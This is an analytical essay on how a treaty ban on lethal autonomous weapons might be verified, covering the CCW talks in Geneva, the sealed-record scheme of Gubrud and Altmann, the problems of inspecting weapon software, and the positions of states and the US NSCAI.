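# Verification proposals for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2022

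## What was to be banned, and what verifying a ban means

Lethal autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a further human decision once a human has activated them. A coalition of non-governmental organizations has campaigned since 2013 for a treaty to ban them, with the support of many states. Governments have discussed the issue in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose protocols prohibit or restrict particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Verification is how members of a treaty find out whether the other members are keeping it. Between 2013 and 2022, a few physicists and policy researchers proposed ways to verify a ban on autonomous weapons. Verifying such a ban is difficult because a lawful weapon and a forbidden one may be the same aircraft running different software.

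### Autonomous, remotely operated and automatic weapons

An autonomous weapon needs sensors, a stored description of what counts as a target, and a program that attacks when the sensor readings match that description. It need not look like a robot or use artificial intelligence. The person who switches it on may not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains.

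The example writers cite most often, a small Turkish attack drone called the Kargu-2, is disputed. A UN report of March 2021 alleged that in Libya it had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers, according to Lawfare, a US website on law and national security. The head of Turkey's defence industries denied that anyone had used the Kargu-2 in this way, but acknowledged that Turkish systems could field the technology. The word "remotely" leaves it unclear whether a human ordered the attacks. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, wrote that weapons that search an area for targets by themselves did not yet exist as a class, but that early models may have been used in Libya in 2020 and in Ukraine in 2023.

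A remotely operated weapon has no crew on board either, but a human at a distance orders each attack. The crew of the American MQ-9 Reaper, for example, sits in a ground station, watches video from the aircraft, picks the target and releases the missile. Software may handle the flight path, take-off and landing, but the aircraft still counts as remotely operated because the crew decides whether to attack. Altmann counted about 40 countries with armed uncrewed aircraft in 2024.

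Read literally, the definition of an autonomous weapon would include mines. A Soviet-designed PMN anti-personnel mine, for example, explodes when somebody steps on it, and nobody decides at that moment that this person should be the victim. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013), which set out the best-known verification scheme, therefore separated "autonomous" from merely "automatic" weapons. It based the distinction on complexity, meaning how much information the system collects and processes, and how intricate the relation is between that information and what the system then does. A treaty could draw this line either with a technical threshold based on a measure of complexity, the paper proposed, or with a list of excluded devices, such as mines, heat-seeking missiles and proximity fuses (which set off a warhead when it comes near its target).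 A list is cruder, but inspectors and lawyers could apply it without first agreeing on how to measure complexity.

Automatic missile-defence guns are an even harder case, because they do select and fire at targets. The American Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects ships, has an automatic mode in which it detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles. A sailor who had to approve each burst would often be too late. Gubrud and Altmann would allow such systems as an exception, under certain conditions. The gun must defend a place or vehicle with people in it, and an accountable human must supervise it. If there is time for a human to decide, the gun must wait as long as is safe. It may never attack people on its own.

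A range of systems between the Reaper and a fully autonomous weapon automate much of an attack but leave the rest to an operator. The US Department of Defense, in a directive of November 2012, called a weapon "semi-autonomous" if it can find, track and rank potential targets but leaves their selection to an operator. Gubrud and Altmann divided an attack into steps (acquiring a target, tracking it, identifying it, grouping and selecting targets, setting priorities, engaging) and noted that software can take over any of them. Under one definition they considered, a system that performs even one of these steps by itself may count as an autonomous weapon, and one that performs them all is fully autonomous. They proposed a narrower prohibition, covering target selection and the decision to attack. The other steps could still be automated, so the treaty would permit machines already capable of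 nearly everything it forbids.

### The talks in Geneva

One reason armed forces want autonomous weapons is that they can react faster than remotely operated ones, which lose seconds to the communication link and perhaps minutes to human thought. Altmann pointed out that this delay hardly matters against a much weaker enemy, but against an equal one it can mean losing the target or the weapon. Opponents raise three objections. Machines may fail to apply the laws of war, which require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. Many people also hold that a machine should not decide to kill a human. Finally, two forces that both rely on machine-speed reactions could end up in a war that neither government chose.

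These objections became a diplomatic matter in 2013. On 22 April organizations from several countries launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, as *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015) recounts. The same spring Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, submitted a report to the UN Human Rights Council urging states to halt the development and use of such weapons while they worked out rules. In November Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic (IHRC), both members of the movement, addressed *The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) to the CCW's delegates. It described the weapons as able to identify and fire on targets "without meaningful human intervention". The campaign's later demand for meaningful human control grew from wording like this.

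CCW members agreed in 2013 to hold an informal meeting of experts, and such meetings took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016. In December 2016 the treaty's Fifth Review Conference replaced them with a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all member states and to outside organizations. It first met on 13–17 November 2017. The group's 2018 report listed four options that delegations had proposed: a binding treaty, a political declaration, further discussion of human control and existing law, and no new measures. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* shows delegations raising much the same options again in 2020, 2021 and 2022.

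The group's most substantial product in these years was a set of 11 guiding principles, which the CCW's members endorsed in 2019. The group had affirmed ten of them in 2018 and added one more in 2019. Under them, international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and humans remain responsible for the weapons' use. The principles are not binding, and none provides for verification. The group then failed to agree on a substantive report for the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, and the conference did little more than extend the group's work into 2022. After sessions in March and July 2022, the group adopted a brief report, in which it affirmed that states are responsible under international law for wrongful acts involving such weapons and recommended that the talks continue.

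The CCW's consensus rule accounts for much of this slow progress. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) notes that any one of the 128 countries that have ratified the treaty can block an agreement, and that any agreement reached is likely to contain only what every state accepts. By Altmann's 2024 count, more than 100 states wanted a legally binding instrument and ten opposed it, yet the CCW could not even open negotiations. The same rule would apply to inspections, so a CCW protocol could include a verification scheme only if the states with the most to hide accepted it, or at least did not object.

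The Seventh Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a new two-year mandate for the GGE to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026). Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and the final text used "elaborate", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. A binding ban under the CCW therefore remains possible, but states have not yet agreed to negotiate one.

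### Verification in arms control

In arms control, verification means collecting and analysing information to judge whether a state keeps its treaty obligations. Computer scientists use the same word for a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Treaty inspectors gather evidence about a state that may be trying to deceive them. That evidence is rarely as conclusive as a proof, so somebody has to decide whether it is good enough.

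Altmann gave the standard reason for verifying a ban. A state that secretly kept the forbidden weapons could defeat one that gave them up, so even a state that would prefer to disarm has a motive to hide some weapons as insurance. Two such states may both cheat out of fear of each other, and reliable checks remove that fear. The incentive to cheat grows with the military advantage it brings, which is likely to be considerable for autonomous weapons because they react so quickly. Some treaties, including the ban on blinding lasers, nonetheless have no verification.

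Verification also matters in domestic politics. The US Senate must approve a treaty by a two-thirds majority, and in 1999 it rejected the treaty banning all nuclear test explosions after a debate in which verifiability was a major issue. The National Academies studied the technical questions at the US government's request and published reports in 2002 and 2012. The United States still has not ratified the treaty. Altmann noted that officials who opposed a limit but preferred not to argue against it openly have sometimes claimed, as a pretext, that it could not be verified.

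Verification relies mainly on four tools, usually in combination. States begin by declaring what they have. Members of the treaties against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions report the numbers, types and status of the weapons they are eliminating. Under the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, now defunct, states supplied photographs of each type of major weapon and, for battle tanks, the calibre of the main gun and the unladen weight. A declaration proves little by itself, but other states can check it, and any undeclared weapon they find is evidence of a violation.

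On-site inspectors visit bases, factories or storage sites and compare what they find with what the state declared. Other states may send the inspectors, or a permanent international body may do so, as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons does for the ban on chemical arms. Gubrud and Altmann wanted a permanent treaty organization for autonomous weapons that would inspect, give technical advice and run inquiries.

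Because inspectors cannot be everywhere, they leave devices behind. A tag gives an object a hard-to-copy identifier, and a seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit. Cameras and other sensors can monitor a site between visits, as long as the host state cannot tamper with them unnoticed.

States also rely on their own intelligence, including satellites, intercepted communications and human sources. Diplomats call the technical part "national technical means". States can use it without the consent of the state under observation, and they can search for undeclared sites, which routine inspectors ordinarily cannot do. Private groups also monitor compliance. The *Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor*, published by non-governmental organizations, is in effect the independent check on the treaties against those weapons.

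No combination of these tools catches every violation, so a government needs a standard for how much verification is enough. Later writers usually quote the one that Paul Nitze, a veteran American arms negotiator, gave the Senate in 1988 during its hearings on the treaty that eliminated intermediate-range nuclear missiles. He said that verification is effective if the United States can detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit. Under this standard, small breaches are acceptable, such as hiding ten tanks above a limit of several thousand, because they bring little advantage. How quickly inspectors must detect a larger violation depends on how long it takes to become a threat and how long rivals need to respond. If a state needs three years to build a forbidden force and its rivals need one year to answer it, inspectors who discover the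 programme after eighteen months have found it in time.

The warning time for autonomous weapons depends heavily on when the violation is taken to begin. If it begins when a technician loads new software into a fleet of remotely operated drones, there may be almost no warning. Gubrud and Altmann put the start earlier. They argued that autonomous weapons that could matter in a major war would need extensive development and testing under full autonomous control, and that a state would find it hard to conceal work on that scale. Their companion piece, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, concluded that inspections and national intelligence should reveal any programme large enough to pose a serious strategic threat. This is close to Nitze's reasoning, and it depends on the forecast that potent autonomy will require long and visible field trials. A state that could do most of its testing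 in simulation, or during ordinary exercises with remotely operated weapons, would leave much less to see.

### ICRAC and the idea of a digital seal

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a non-governmental organization, published Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann's paper on 31 May 2013. ICRAC's co-founders include Peter Asaro of The New School in New York, the guest in Carnegie Council's *Killer Robots, Ethics, & Governance, with Peter Asaro* (2020). Gubrud, an experimental physicist by training, was then a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton University's Program on Science and Global Security. Altmann, a physicist and peace researcher at TU Dortmund University in Germany, had worked on the technical problems of disarmament since 1985. Sauer's *ICRAC Working Paper Series launched* (2013) presented the paper's technical part as a "first conceptual sketch".

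The sketch depends on the hash, a standard tool of computer security. A hash function turns any file into a short code of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single bit of the file gives an entirely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash or to construct a second file with the same hash. Somebody who holds only the hash can do no better than guess the whole file and test the guess, which is hopeless for a long video recording. A state could therefore hand over the hash of a secret record today and keep the record itself. If it releases the record a year later, the recipient computes the hash again and compares the two codes. A match shows that nobody has altered the record since the state handed over the hash. Gubrud and Altmann described the hash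 as a digital seal. It works roughly like an inspector's seal on a container, except that the inspector need not see the contents until the state chooses to reveal them.

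## Why autonomy in software was said to be unverifiable

Gubrud and Altmann wrote in 2013 that it is "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon's software contains no autonomous option, and that states would consider the attempt far too intrusive. They therefore proposed sealed records instead of inspecting the weapon itself. Both men supported a ban, but a US government commission later described a similar difficulty and counted it as a reason against a treaty.

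The argument has five steps. First, the same aircraft can attack under remote control or by itself. Second, the difference may be a software setting or an update. Third, states will not show foreign inspectors the software of their weapons. Fourth, inspectors who did see it could not reliably tell what it would do. Fifth, the owner could replace the software the day after it passed inspection. Altmann made all of these points except the fourth in 2024.

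### One aircraft, two ways to attack

An uncrewed aircraft that attacks by remote control already carries most of what an autonomous attack requires: cameras or radar, a computer, a weapon and a release mechanism. According to Altmann, the only difference was in the control software, which either requires a human command before an attack or allows the on-board computer to start one. An inspector cannot tell which by walking around the aircraft.

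The point applies less well to older or simpler weapons. Some remotely operated aircraft do little more than send video to the ground, and would need new hardware to recognise targets on board, which an inspector might find. Gubrud and Altmann accordingly referred to vehicles that already have sophisticated sensors and general-purpose computers. However, even with a simple aircraft, a program in the ground station could choose targets and send the same attack command that an operator would have sent. The aircraft's hardware and software would then be as declared, and an inspector would have to examine the ground station to discover the violation.

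Gubrud and Altmann described two ways of making a weapon autonomous. The quicker one starts from a semi-autonomous weapon, which waits only for the operator's "go". The operator's signal is one input to the routine that releases the weapon. A programmer could remove the human by having the routine treat the top-ranked target as approved, or treat ten seconds without a response as approval. Gubrud and Altmann compared this conversion to throwing a switch. The slower one starts from an ordinary remotely operated weapon, which also needs new software for all the steps before approval. They thought this conversion might also become a matter of installing software if technology kept developing as it had.

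Installing the software may take minutes, but an armed force would also want to know how often the altered weapon attacks the wrong target. This is one reason to accept Gubrud and Altmann's forecast that potent autonomous weapons will need large trials. As a statistical rule of thumb, if a weapon makes no error in *n* independent trials, its owner can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing with that confidence that fewer than one attack in a thousand goes wrong therefore takes about 3,000 error-free trials, and the owner would have to repeat them for each kind of terrain or weather in which the result might differ.

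The Pentagon's 2012 directive also requires further testing when a software revision changes how an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon operates, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* (2021), a chapter in the final report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Senior officials must approve a lethal autonomous weapon when development begins and again before forces receive it, but a government less worried about errors could skip these tests and approvals.

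Some trials useful for developing a forbidden weapon would look lawful. During a lawful exercise with a semi-autonomous weapon, engineers can record which target the software ranked first and compare it with the operator's choice. They could learn a good deal about target recognition from a few thousand comparisons, and an inspector would have no grounds to object. They would learn much less about how a swarm behaves when nobody intervenes, because each weapon's action changes the situation for the others. Gubrud and Altmann's forecast about tests under full autonomous control is most convincing for swarms.

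A secret programme also needs people to write and test the software. Gubrud and Altmann wanted national laws to require soldiers and citizens to refuse such work and report it. An informant can reveal what software is for, which inspectors cannot learn by examining aircraft. This helps only where people can report their own government without ruinous consequences, which a treaty cannot guarantee.

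### Why states keep the software closed

Writers on both sides of the debate expected states to keep inspectors away from weapon software. Altmann thought armed forces would certainly regard such an inspection as much too intrusive, and NSCAI judged that it would endanger the security of the weapons. Christian Alwardt, a physicist at the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, wrote in *Arms Control of Unmanned Weapons Systems* (2021) that states want others to treat their weapons as "black boxes", with no view of how they work inside. He wrote the article for the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a military study centre that works with NATO.

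States have practical reasons to keep this software secret. Target-recognition software contains information about an enemy's equipment, so it reveals how much its owner knows. An enemy who learns which features the software depends on can hide or imitate them. One who finds a programming error may be able to disable the weapon or even take it over. The damage would extend beyond the inspected aircraft, since the whole fleet probably runs the same code.

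Still, this step of the argument is a forecast about what governments will accept, and none of these writers cited a state that had been asked and refused. Under earlier treaties, governments have allowed inspectors into secret military sites when procedures limited what the visitors could learn. Altmann mentioned the Trilateral Initiative and the United Kingdom–Norway Initiative as examples of the cooperation that his own scheme would need for hardware tests. Both dealt with nuclear weapons or their materials. For such work, specialists developed an instrument that measures a secret object but displays only a pass or a fail. Software may be harder to inspect this way, but the nuclear work shows that an object can be inspected in some ways and remain secret.

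Gubrud and Altmann assumed that treaty members would accept on-site inspections, some sharing of data, and recording devices of openly known design, provided that the information disclosed was strictly limited and the cost was not excessive. They assumed that members would not accept inspection of the control software itself.

### Reading the code

NSCAI wrote as if access to a state's code at short notice would be enough for verification, and Altmann allowed that an inspection might find no violation. Alwardt was more doubtful. He wrote that nobody can assess a weapon's software from the outside and that arms control has no reliable instruments for checking program code, algorithms and data sets. None of the three explained what would go wrong if a competent team examined the code, but several difficulties are familiar from computer science.

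One difficulty with inspecting software is that inspectors would read source code, the text that programmers write, while the weapon runs machine code that another program has produced from it. Inspectors would have to repeat the translation, compare the result with what is stored in the weapon, and make sure that the weapon has no second copy elsewhere. If the weapon recognises targets with a neural network, much of its behaviour depends on millions of numbers that no programmer wrote and that nobody can read like instructions. A network that recognises tanks may also work equally well in a lawful semi-autonomous weapon and an unlawful autonomous one.

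Testing the weapon would not make up for these gaps. A state could hide the autonomous mode behind a secret 128-bit code and send that code by radio on the first day of a war. With about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible codes, inspectors making a billion attempts per second would need about 10²² years to try them all. An inspector reading the source code might notice the routine that checks for the secret code, unless the state had left that routine out of the copy it handed over.

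Confirming compliance is also harder than proving a violation, because inspectors must rule out every forbidden routine rather than find one. No general method exists for this. A theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 shows that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have that property or none do.

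The theorem still allows proofs about a property of one particular program, especially a short one written to make the proof easy. An engineer could design a weapon in which a small, separate component blocks every release until it receives an operator's command. Inspectors would then have to understand that component and confirm that no other signal can fire the weapon. Proposals to inspect only parts of a weapon rest on a similar idea. The claim that inspectors could not read the software is therefore strong for large existing systems whose designers never expected an inspection, but much weaker for weapons built to be inspected. A treaty would have to persuade states to build such weapons.

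### Replacing a version that passed

Altmann relied most on the last step. Even if inspectors found nothing, he wrote, the owner could quickly upload a modified version of the software that attacks autonomously. Older arms control faced this problem less. Copying a file onto 500 aircraft could take an afternoon, but a state that has destroyed 500 tanks under a treaty needs factories, steel and many months to replace them, and satellites may see the work.

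If inspectors announce a visit a day ahead, technicians can also replace the forbidden version with the declared one before the inspectors arrive. This is presumably why NSCAI specified access at short notice. But even a few hours may be enough to make the change, and inspectors who arrive unannounced still need permission to enter.

A hash reported by an aircraft does not prove which software the aircraft is running. Inspectors could record the hash of the approved software and later compare it with the one the aircraft reports, but the aircraft's own computer produces that report, and forbidden software can include an instruction to report the old hash. Inspectors would need a part of the computer that the owner cannot alter, so they would then have to establish that the hardware can be trusted.

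Alwardt also objected that inspectors would have to examine so many individual machines that the work would soon exceed the capacity of any inspection body. Random sampling would reduce the number of inspections. If 25 aircraft in a fleet of 500 carry forbidden software, inspectors who check 50 at random have about a 93% chance of finding at least one of them. This assumes that they can recognise the software and that the owner has no time to remove it. Sampling would not detect an update that technicians install after the inspectors leave.

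Of the five steps, this one is the hardest to answer for weapons as armed forces now build them. However, it only rules out certifying that a weapon will be unable to attack autonomously in the future. The conclusion that a ban cannot be verified also depends on assuming that verification means certifying weapons in advance. Gubrud and Altmann rejected that assumption and proposed using the sealed records to check, after an attack, whether a human had ordered it.

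### What inspectors could see from outside

A wider ban, on all armed uncrewed vehicles, would avoid the software problem. Gubrud and Altmann called it "straightforward to verify", because inspectors would only have to recognise such a vehicle. Most have no room for a crew, which distinguishes them from piloted aircraft and crewed tanks. Altmann later also listed features that show a vehicle can carry weapons: bomb bays, machine guns, and the fittings under the wings or fuselage that hold bombs and missiles. Inspectors could check for these at bases and observe military manoeuvres, as they did under the treaty on conventional forces in Europe.

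Altmann considered a ban on all armed drones the best solution for international security and verification, but out of reach because too many countries had them and would not give them up soon. About 30 countries were producing or developing their own. Under a ban limited to autonomous weapons, armed forces would lose few weapons they already depend on, but the ban would lack the visible difference that makes the wider one easy to check.

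A missing cockpit does not help verify the narrower ban, because a remotely piloted Reaper has no cockpit either. The radio equipment is more informative. An uncrewed armed vehicle without a receiver cannot take an attack order from a distant operator, so it must be an autonomous weapon or one of the simple automatic devices that a treaty might exempt. A link too slow to carry usable images would also raise questions, since the operator could hardly judge the target. Armed underwater vehicles deserve particular attention because radio waves travel only a short way through seawater.

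A working radio link does little to show that a weapon is not autonomous, because the owner of an autonomous weapon would probably want one anyway, to supervise the weapon, call it back or receive its pictures. Inspectors who looked for missing links would catch weapons designed only for autonomous use but miss those that can also be controlled remotely, which are the weapons that make the software argument troubling.

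Gubrud and Altmann acknowledged a significant risk that states would secretly prepare autonomous options for weapons officially under human control, especially weapons meant to attack an enemy's major weapon systems, perhaps in swarms. They judged their combination of inspections, technical safeguards and investigations sufficient for autonomous weapons that attack people and non-strategic military targets, but wrote that states might have to add stronger and more specific measures for matters of strategic concern.

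### Military indeterminacy

Alwardt's article raised a different problem, which he called "military indeterminacy". It can be unclear whether an uncrewed vehicle is a military system at all, a question that comes before that of who orders the attack. He wrote that for some vehicles, the answer will probably become certain only through their use and its effects.

The difficulty comes from dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications. Uncrewed vehicles consist largely of such components, many of them from civilian industry, and their military value depends on how the components and the software work together. A high payload used to be a reliable sign that an aircraft was meant to carry weapons, but manufacturers now also build high-payload civilian drones for scientific research and transporting goods. Weapon mounts, targeting equipment and attack software remain good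 evidence, but an owner can sometimes remove or replace them, in which case an inspection shows only how the vehicle was equipped that day.

According to Alwardt, traditional arms control counted weapons of clearly defined types. Counting still works for machines with unmistakable and unalterable military features, and he gave the X-47B, an American stealth drone prototype, as a rare example. It fails for a cargo drone that becomes a bomber when someone attaches a bomb rack.

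This weakens the claim that inspectors could easily verify a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles. They could still find weapons and weapon mounts during a visit, but they could not show that a state's unarmed drones would stay unarmed. How much this matters depends on the threat. A few drones improvised as bombers might kill many people without changing the balance between two large armed forces, whereas a big fleet would need munitions, trained crews and exercises that other states could observe.

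Under a ban on autonomous weapons alone, indeterminacy adds to the software problem but does not cause it. A Reaper with its missiles attached is plainly a military aircraft, but an inspector still cannot tell whether it could choose its own targets. A civilian drone with room for a bomb would remain ambiguous even if inspectors could read every line of its software. Writers who treat the two problems as one make verification look harder than either problem shows it to be.

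Alwardt argued that the lack of reliable verification was no reason to pause the talks, and that states could begin with voluntary openness about their uncrewed weapons. He also suggested international rules of engagement to restrict how and where armed forces use such weapons. These rules would apply whether a vehicle was built for civilian or military purposes. Somebody would still have to verify compliance, and he cited Gubrud and Altmann's paper as an early attempt to address this.

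### What governments said in Geneva

The argument that autonomy in software cannot be verified is easy to find among researchers, but governments opposed to a ban mostly gave other reasons in the documents they submitted to the talks. A perfect inspection method that revealed no secrets would remove objections about verifiability, but objections about definitions, timing or military benefit would remain.

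From the start, states had no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. France and the United States said in 2014 that it was too early to define the term, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Seminar's *Playing the long game on autonomous weapons* (2020) reports that British officials maintained that no existing weapon was autonomous by their own criteria. Without an agreed definition, even inspectors with a perfect method would not know what to look for.

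Russia combined the objection about definitions with one about timing. In a working paper, the Russian Federation (2018) complained of "speculative discussions divorced from reality", which it blamed on the absence of any operating autonomous weapons and of a shared understanding of the term's meaning. In a later submission, written after states had extended the talks to 2026, it still held that the lack of an agreed definition complicated the subject.

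A second working paper, the Russian Federation's *Potential opportunities and limitations of military uses of lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2019), contains the fullest statement of Russia's case in these years. It does not claim that a ban would be impossible to verify. Russia argued that autonomous weapons could be more efficient than human operators and less prone to error, because an operator's mental and physical state would no longer affect the attack. It said this greater accuracy would reduce unintended strikes on civilians. Russia wanted to confine the talks to fully autonomous systems "other than ordnance", which would apparently exclude munitions that choose their own targets. It also considered existing law sufficient.

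Parts of that paper would nonetheless obstruct verification. Russia accepted that humans must be able to intervene in a weapon's operation, but insisted that each state choose its own forms and methods of control, which would leave inspectors with no common standard to apply. Russia also opposed any universal, mandatory procedure for weapon reviews, in which a state examines for itself whether a new weapon is lawful. It described a national system that checks Russian weapons against their specifications throughout development and service, but the paper offered other states no way to confirm what those weapons could do.

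Seminar describes China's position as equivocal, noting that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots listed China among the states calling for a ban, with the reservation that China opposed the use of autonomous weapons but not their development. Under a treaty that banned only use, the software argument would matter much less. States could lawfully own weapons with an autonomous mode, so inspectors would have no reason to search for one and would need to check only how the weapons were used.

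India and China joined Russia in resisting a binding treaty, according to the Russian PIR Center's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in the Context of Multinational Disarmament* (2024), an account sympathetic to Russia's position. The reasons it gives are that restrictions would be premature, that existing law is adequate, and that the weapons could bring military and humanitarian benefits. Another objection in the paper is that whether human control is "meaningful" is a value judgment, which states could use for their own purposes. This objection is more relevant to verification, since inspectors need a standard they can apply, but better access to software would not make "meaningful" more precise.

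Verification was just as marginal in the proposals that states put forward. *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Anand and Puscas, 2023), a study from the UN's disarmament institute, compares the proposals before the GGE up to 2022 under eleven themes, chosen to cover the key elements of the proposals and of earlier discussions. Verification is not one of the themes, which include human control, accountability, weapon reviews, risk mitigation and the peaceful uses of AI. Concerns about dual-use technology fall under the last of these.

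The United States, the United Kingdom and four other countries proposed principles and good practices in March 2022, as Anand and Puscas recount. Each state would apply them through its own national system and could share its experience voluntarily. The draft Protocol VI, which Argentina, the Philippines and six other states submitted that July, would have been binding. For compliance, it relied on each state to act within its own jurisdiction, and on annual reports and an annual conference. So the supporters of new law did not make inspections a central demand either.

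On this evidence, few governments made the verifiability argument on the record between 2014 and 2022. Some delegates may have raised it in discussions that the working papers do not capture. But if it had been a main reason for opposing a treaty, it would probably appear in Russia's 2019 paper or among the eleven themes.

### The US commission's finding

The clearest official statement that autonomy in software could not be verified came from outside the Geneva talks, in the March 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). Congress had created the commission to advise it and the president on artificial intelligence and national security. The report recommended against a global ban on autonomous weapons. The commission was influential in Washington, but it did not speak for the US delegation to the CCW.

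NSCAI gave three reasons for opposing a ban. First, states had not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, and any definition clear enough to be useful might restrict weapons the United States already had. Second, compliance "could not be verified", since states had no feasible way to show one another whether a particular weapon was autonomous. Third, a ban would harm American interests, because Russia and China would probably break it while the United States and its allies obeyed.

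The commission's argument about verification relies almost entirely on secrecy. Inspectors would need the underlying code at short notice, and states were unlikely to give it to them. The commission did not argue that inspectors would fail to understand the code. It also did not consider whether they could check a ban without reading the code, at least in the part of the chapter where it rejected the treaty.

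A few pages later, NSCAI repeated that arms control of AI-enabled weapons was "currently technically unverifiable", but added that future binding limits would probably require effective verification. It urged the Departments of Defense and Energy to lead research on the problem. One idea was for weapons to produce records of their operation that others could authenticate, and for international inspectors to spot-check these records when they suspected a violation. This closely resembles what Gubrud and Altmann had proposed eight years earlier, though the chapter's notes do not cite them. The commission therefore treated the problem as a gap in current technology, and had at least a rough idea of how to fill it.

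NSCAI did not require verification for every commitment, either. It wanted the United States, Russia and China to pledge that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons. It conceded that such pledges could not be verified but said they might still be stabilising, because a state that believes its rivals are keeping humans in control has less reason to automate its own forces. The commission did not explain why an unverifiable promise was worth having for nuclear weapons but not for autonomous ones, even though its low opinion of Russian and Chinese promises applied to both.

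Better verification alone would probably not have changed NSCAI's recommendation against a ban. The commission thought that requiring a human to authorise every step of an attack was neither realistic nor desirable, and it expected well-tested autonomous weapons to reduce civilian casualties. *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, published by the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, attributes the commission's refusal to the military importance of autonomy and to distrust of Russia and China. NSCAI did not rule out agreements on specific types of weapon once compliance could be verified.

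### Whether the objection is a pretext

Altmann found it striking in 2024 that verifiability did not yet play a prominent role in this debate, although it had in earlier ones. He wrote that some observers mentioned it as a problem, but he named only NSCAI. He had followed the subject for more than a decade but did not count government statements, so this is his impression. The documents from Geneva are consistent with it.

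Altmann's charge that the objection served as a pretext in earlier debates is harder to check. He said this happened in governments' internal discussions but named no official or document. He also mentioned the US Senate's debate on the nuclear test ban, but that debate does not show that the senators who raised verifiability were insincere. Altmann also has an interest in the matter, because he co-wrote the scheme meant to answer the objection.

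The charge that the verification problem was a pretext fits the debate on autonomous weapons poorly, at least up to 2022. A pretext is useful to a government that wants to hide its real reason, but Russia said openly that the weapons could be militarily useful and that it wanted no new law. NSCAI listed American strategic interests alongside the verification problem, and it also called for research, which would be odd if the problem were only an excuse.

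States may rely on the objection more if formal negotiations begin, because a government that has agreed to negotiate can no longer say that the subject is premature. Asking a government what evidence of compliance it would accept could show whether its objection is a pretext or a real concern. A government with a real concern should be able to describe such evidence, even if nobody can yet produce it.

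## Checking the human decision instead of the weapon

Gubrud and Altmann avoided the software problem by proposing that inspectors check attacks instead of weapons. Under their treaty, an accountable human would have to decide on each attack, and the treaty organization could later ask for evidence that a human had done so. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer (2021) called this kind of rule a positive obligation, something states must do, as opposed to a prohibition on a category of weapons. He allowed that the two might be aspects of the same thing, but treated them as different approaches.

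Checking the human decision requires different evidence from checking the weapon. To show that a human ordered a particular attack, a state needs evidence about one past event, which a later software update cannot change.

The disadvantage is that a state could build a fleet with an autonomous mode and leave the mode unused until a major war. Until then, every record would show a human in control. Nitze's standard requires detection in time to respond, and the discovery might come too late to meet it. Because the records would verify only how a state used its weapons, Gubrud and Altmann kept the prohibition on developing and owning autonomous weapons, which inspections and national intelligence would have to police.

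### From the Berlin Statement to the 2013 paper

ICRAC's four founders, including Altmann, began more cautiously. In their *Mission Statement* (2009), they asked only for a discussion that would consider prohibiting armed autonomous systems, and added that machines should not be allowed to decide to kill people. At an experts' workshop in Berlin in 2010, a majority of participants endorsed a stronger text, the Berlin Statement. They declared it "unacceptable for machines to control, determine, or decide upon the application of force" in war, and wanted at least one person to be personally and legally responsible for each such decision. Twenty-one participants, including Altmann, Gubrud and Sauer, signed by name. Others disagreed about the wording, the ethics or the political strategy.

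Gubrud had presented the first version, which he called the "Principle of Human Control". He explained his reasoning two years later in a personal essay on ICRAC's website, *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*. He doubted that a ban could be justified just by saying that machines could not tell civilians from combatants, as opponents of autonomous weapons often did. He argued that humans make such mistakes too, and that a robot that recognises armed people might kill fewer bystanders than a 500-pound bomb dropped on the same building. If accuracy were the main concern, he wrote, that would be a reason to regulate the weapons until the technology was good enough. He wanted a new principle that would apply however accurate the machines became.

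The signatories in Berlin called their principle "verifiable" but did not explain how to verify it. Gubrud's essay contains the beginning of a method. He wanted states to keep any data they record about decisions to use force and make it available for judicial review. Under the 2013 paper's proposal, a treaty organization would have access to such records. States would give up weapons that can select and engage targets autonomously, and would ensure that an accountable human selects the target and decides to engage it each time a robotic weapon uses force, lethal or not.

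In their post *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann conceded that it might be impractical to verify a ban on autonomous weapons "as such", but thought it might well be possible to verify a requirement for accountable human control over each use of force.

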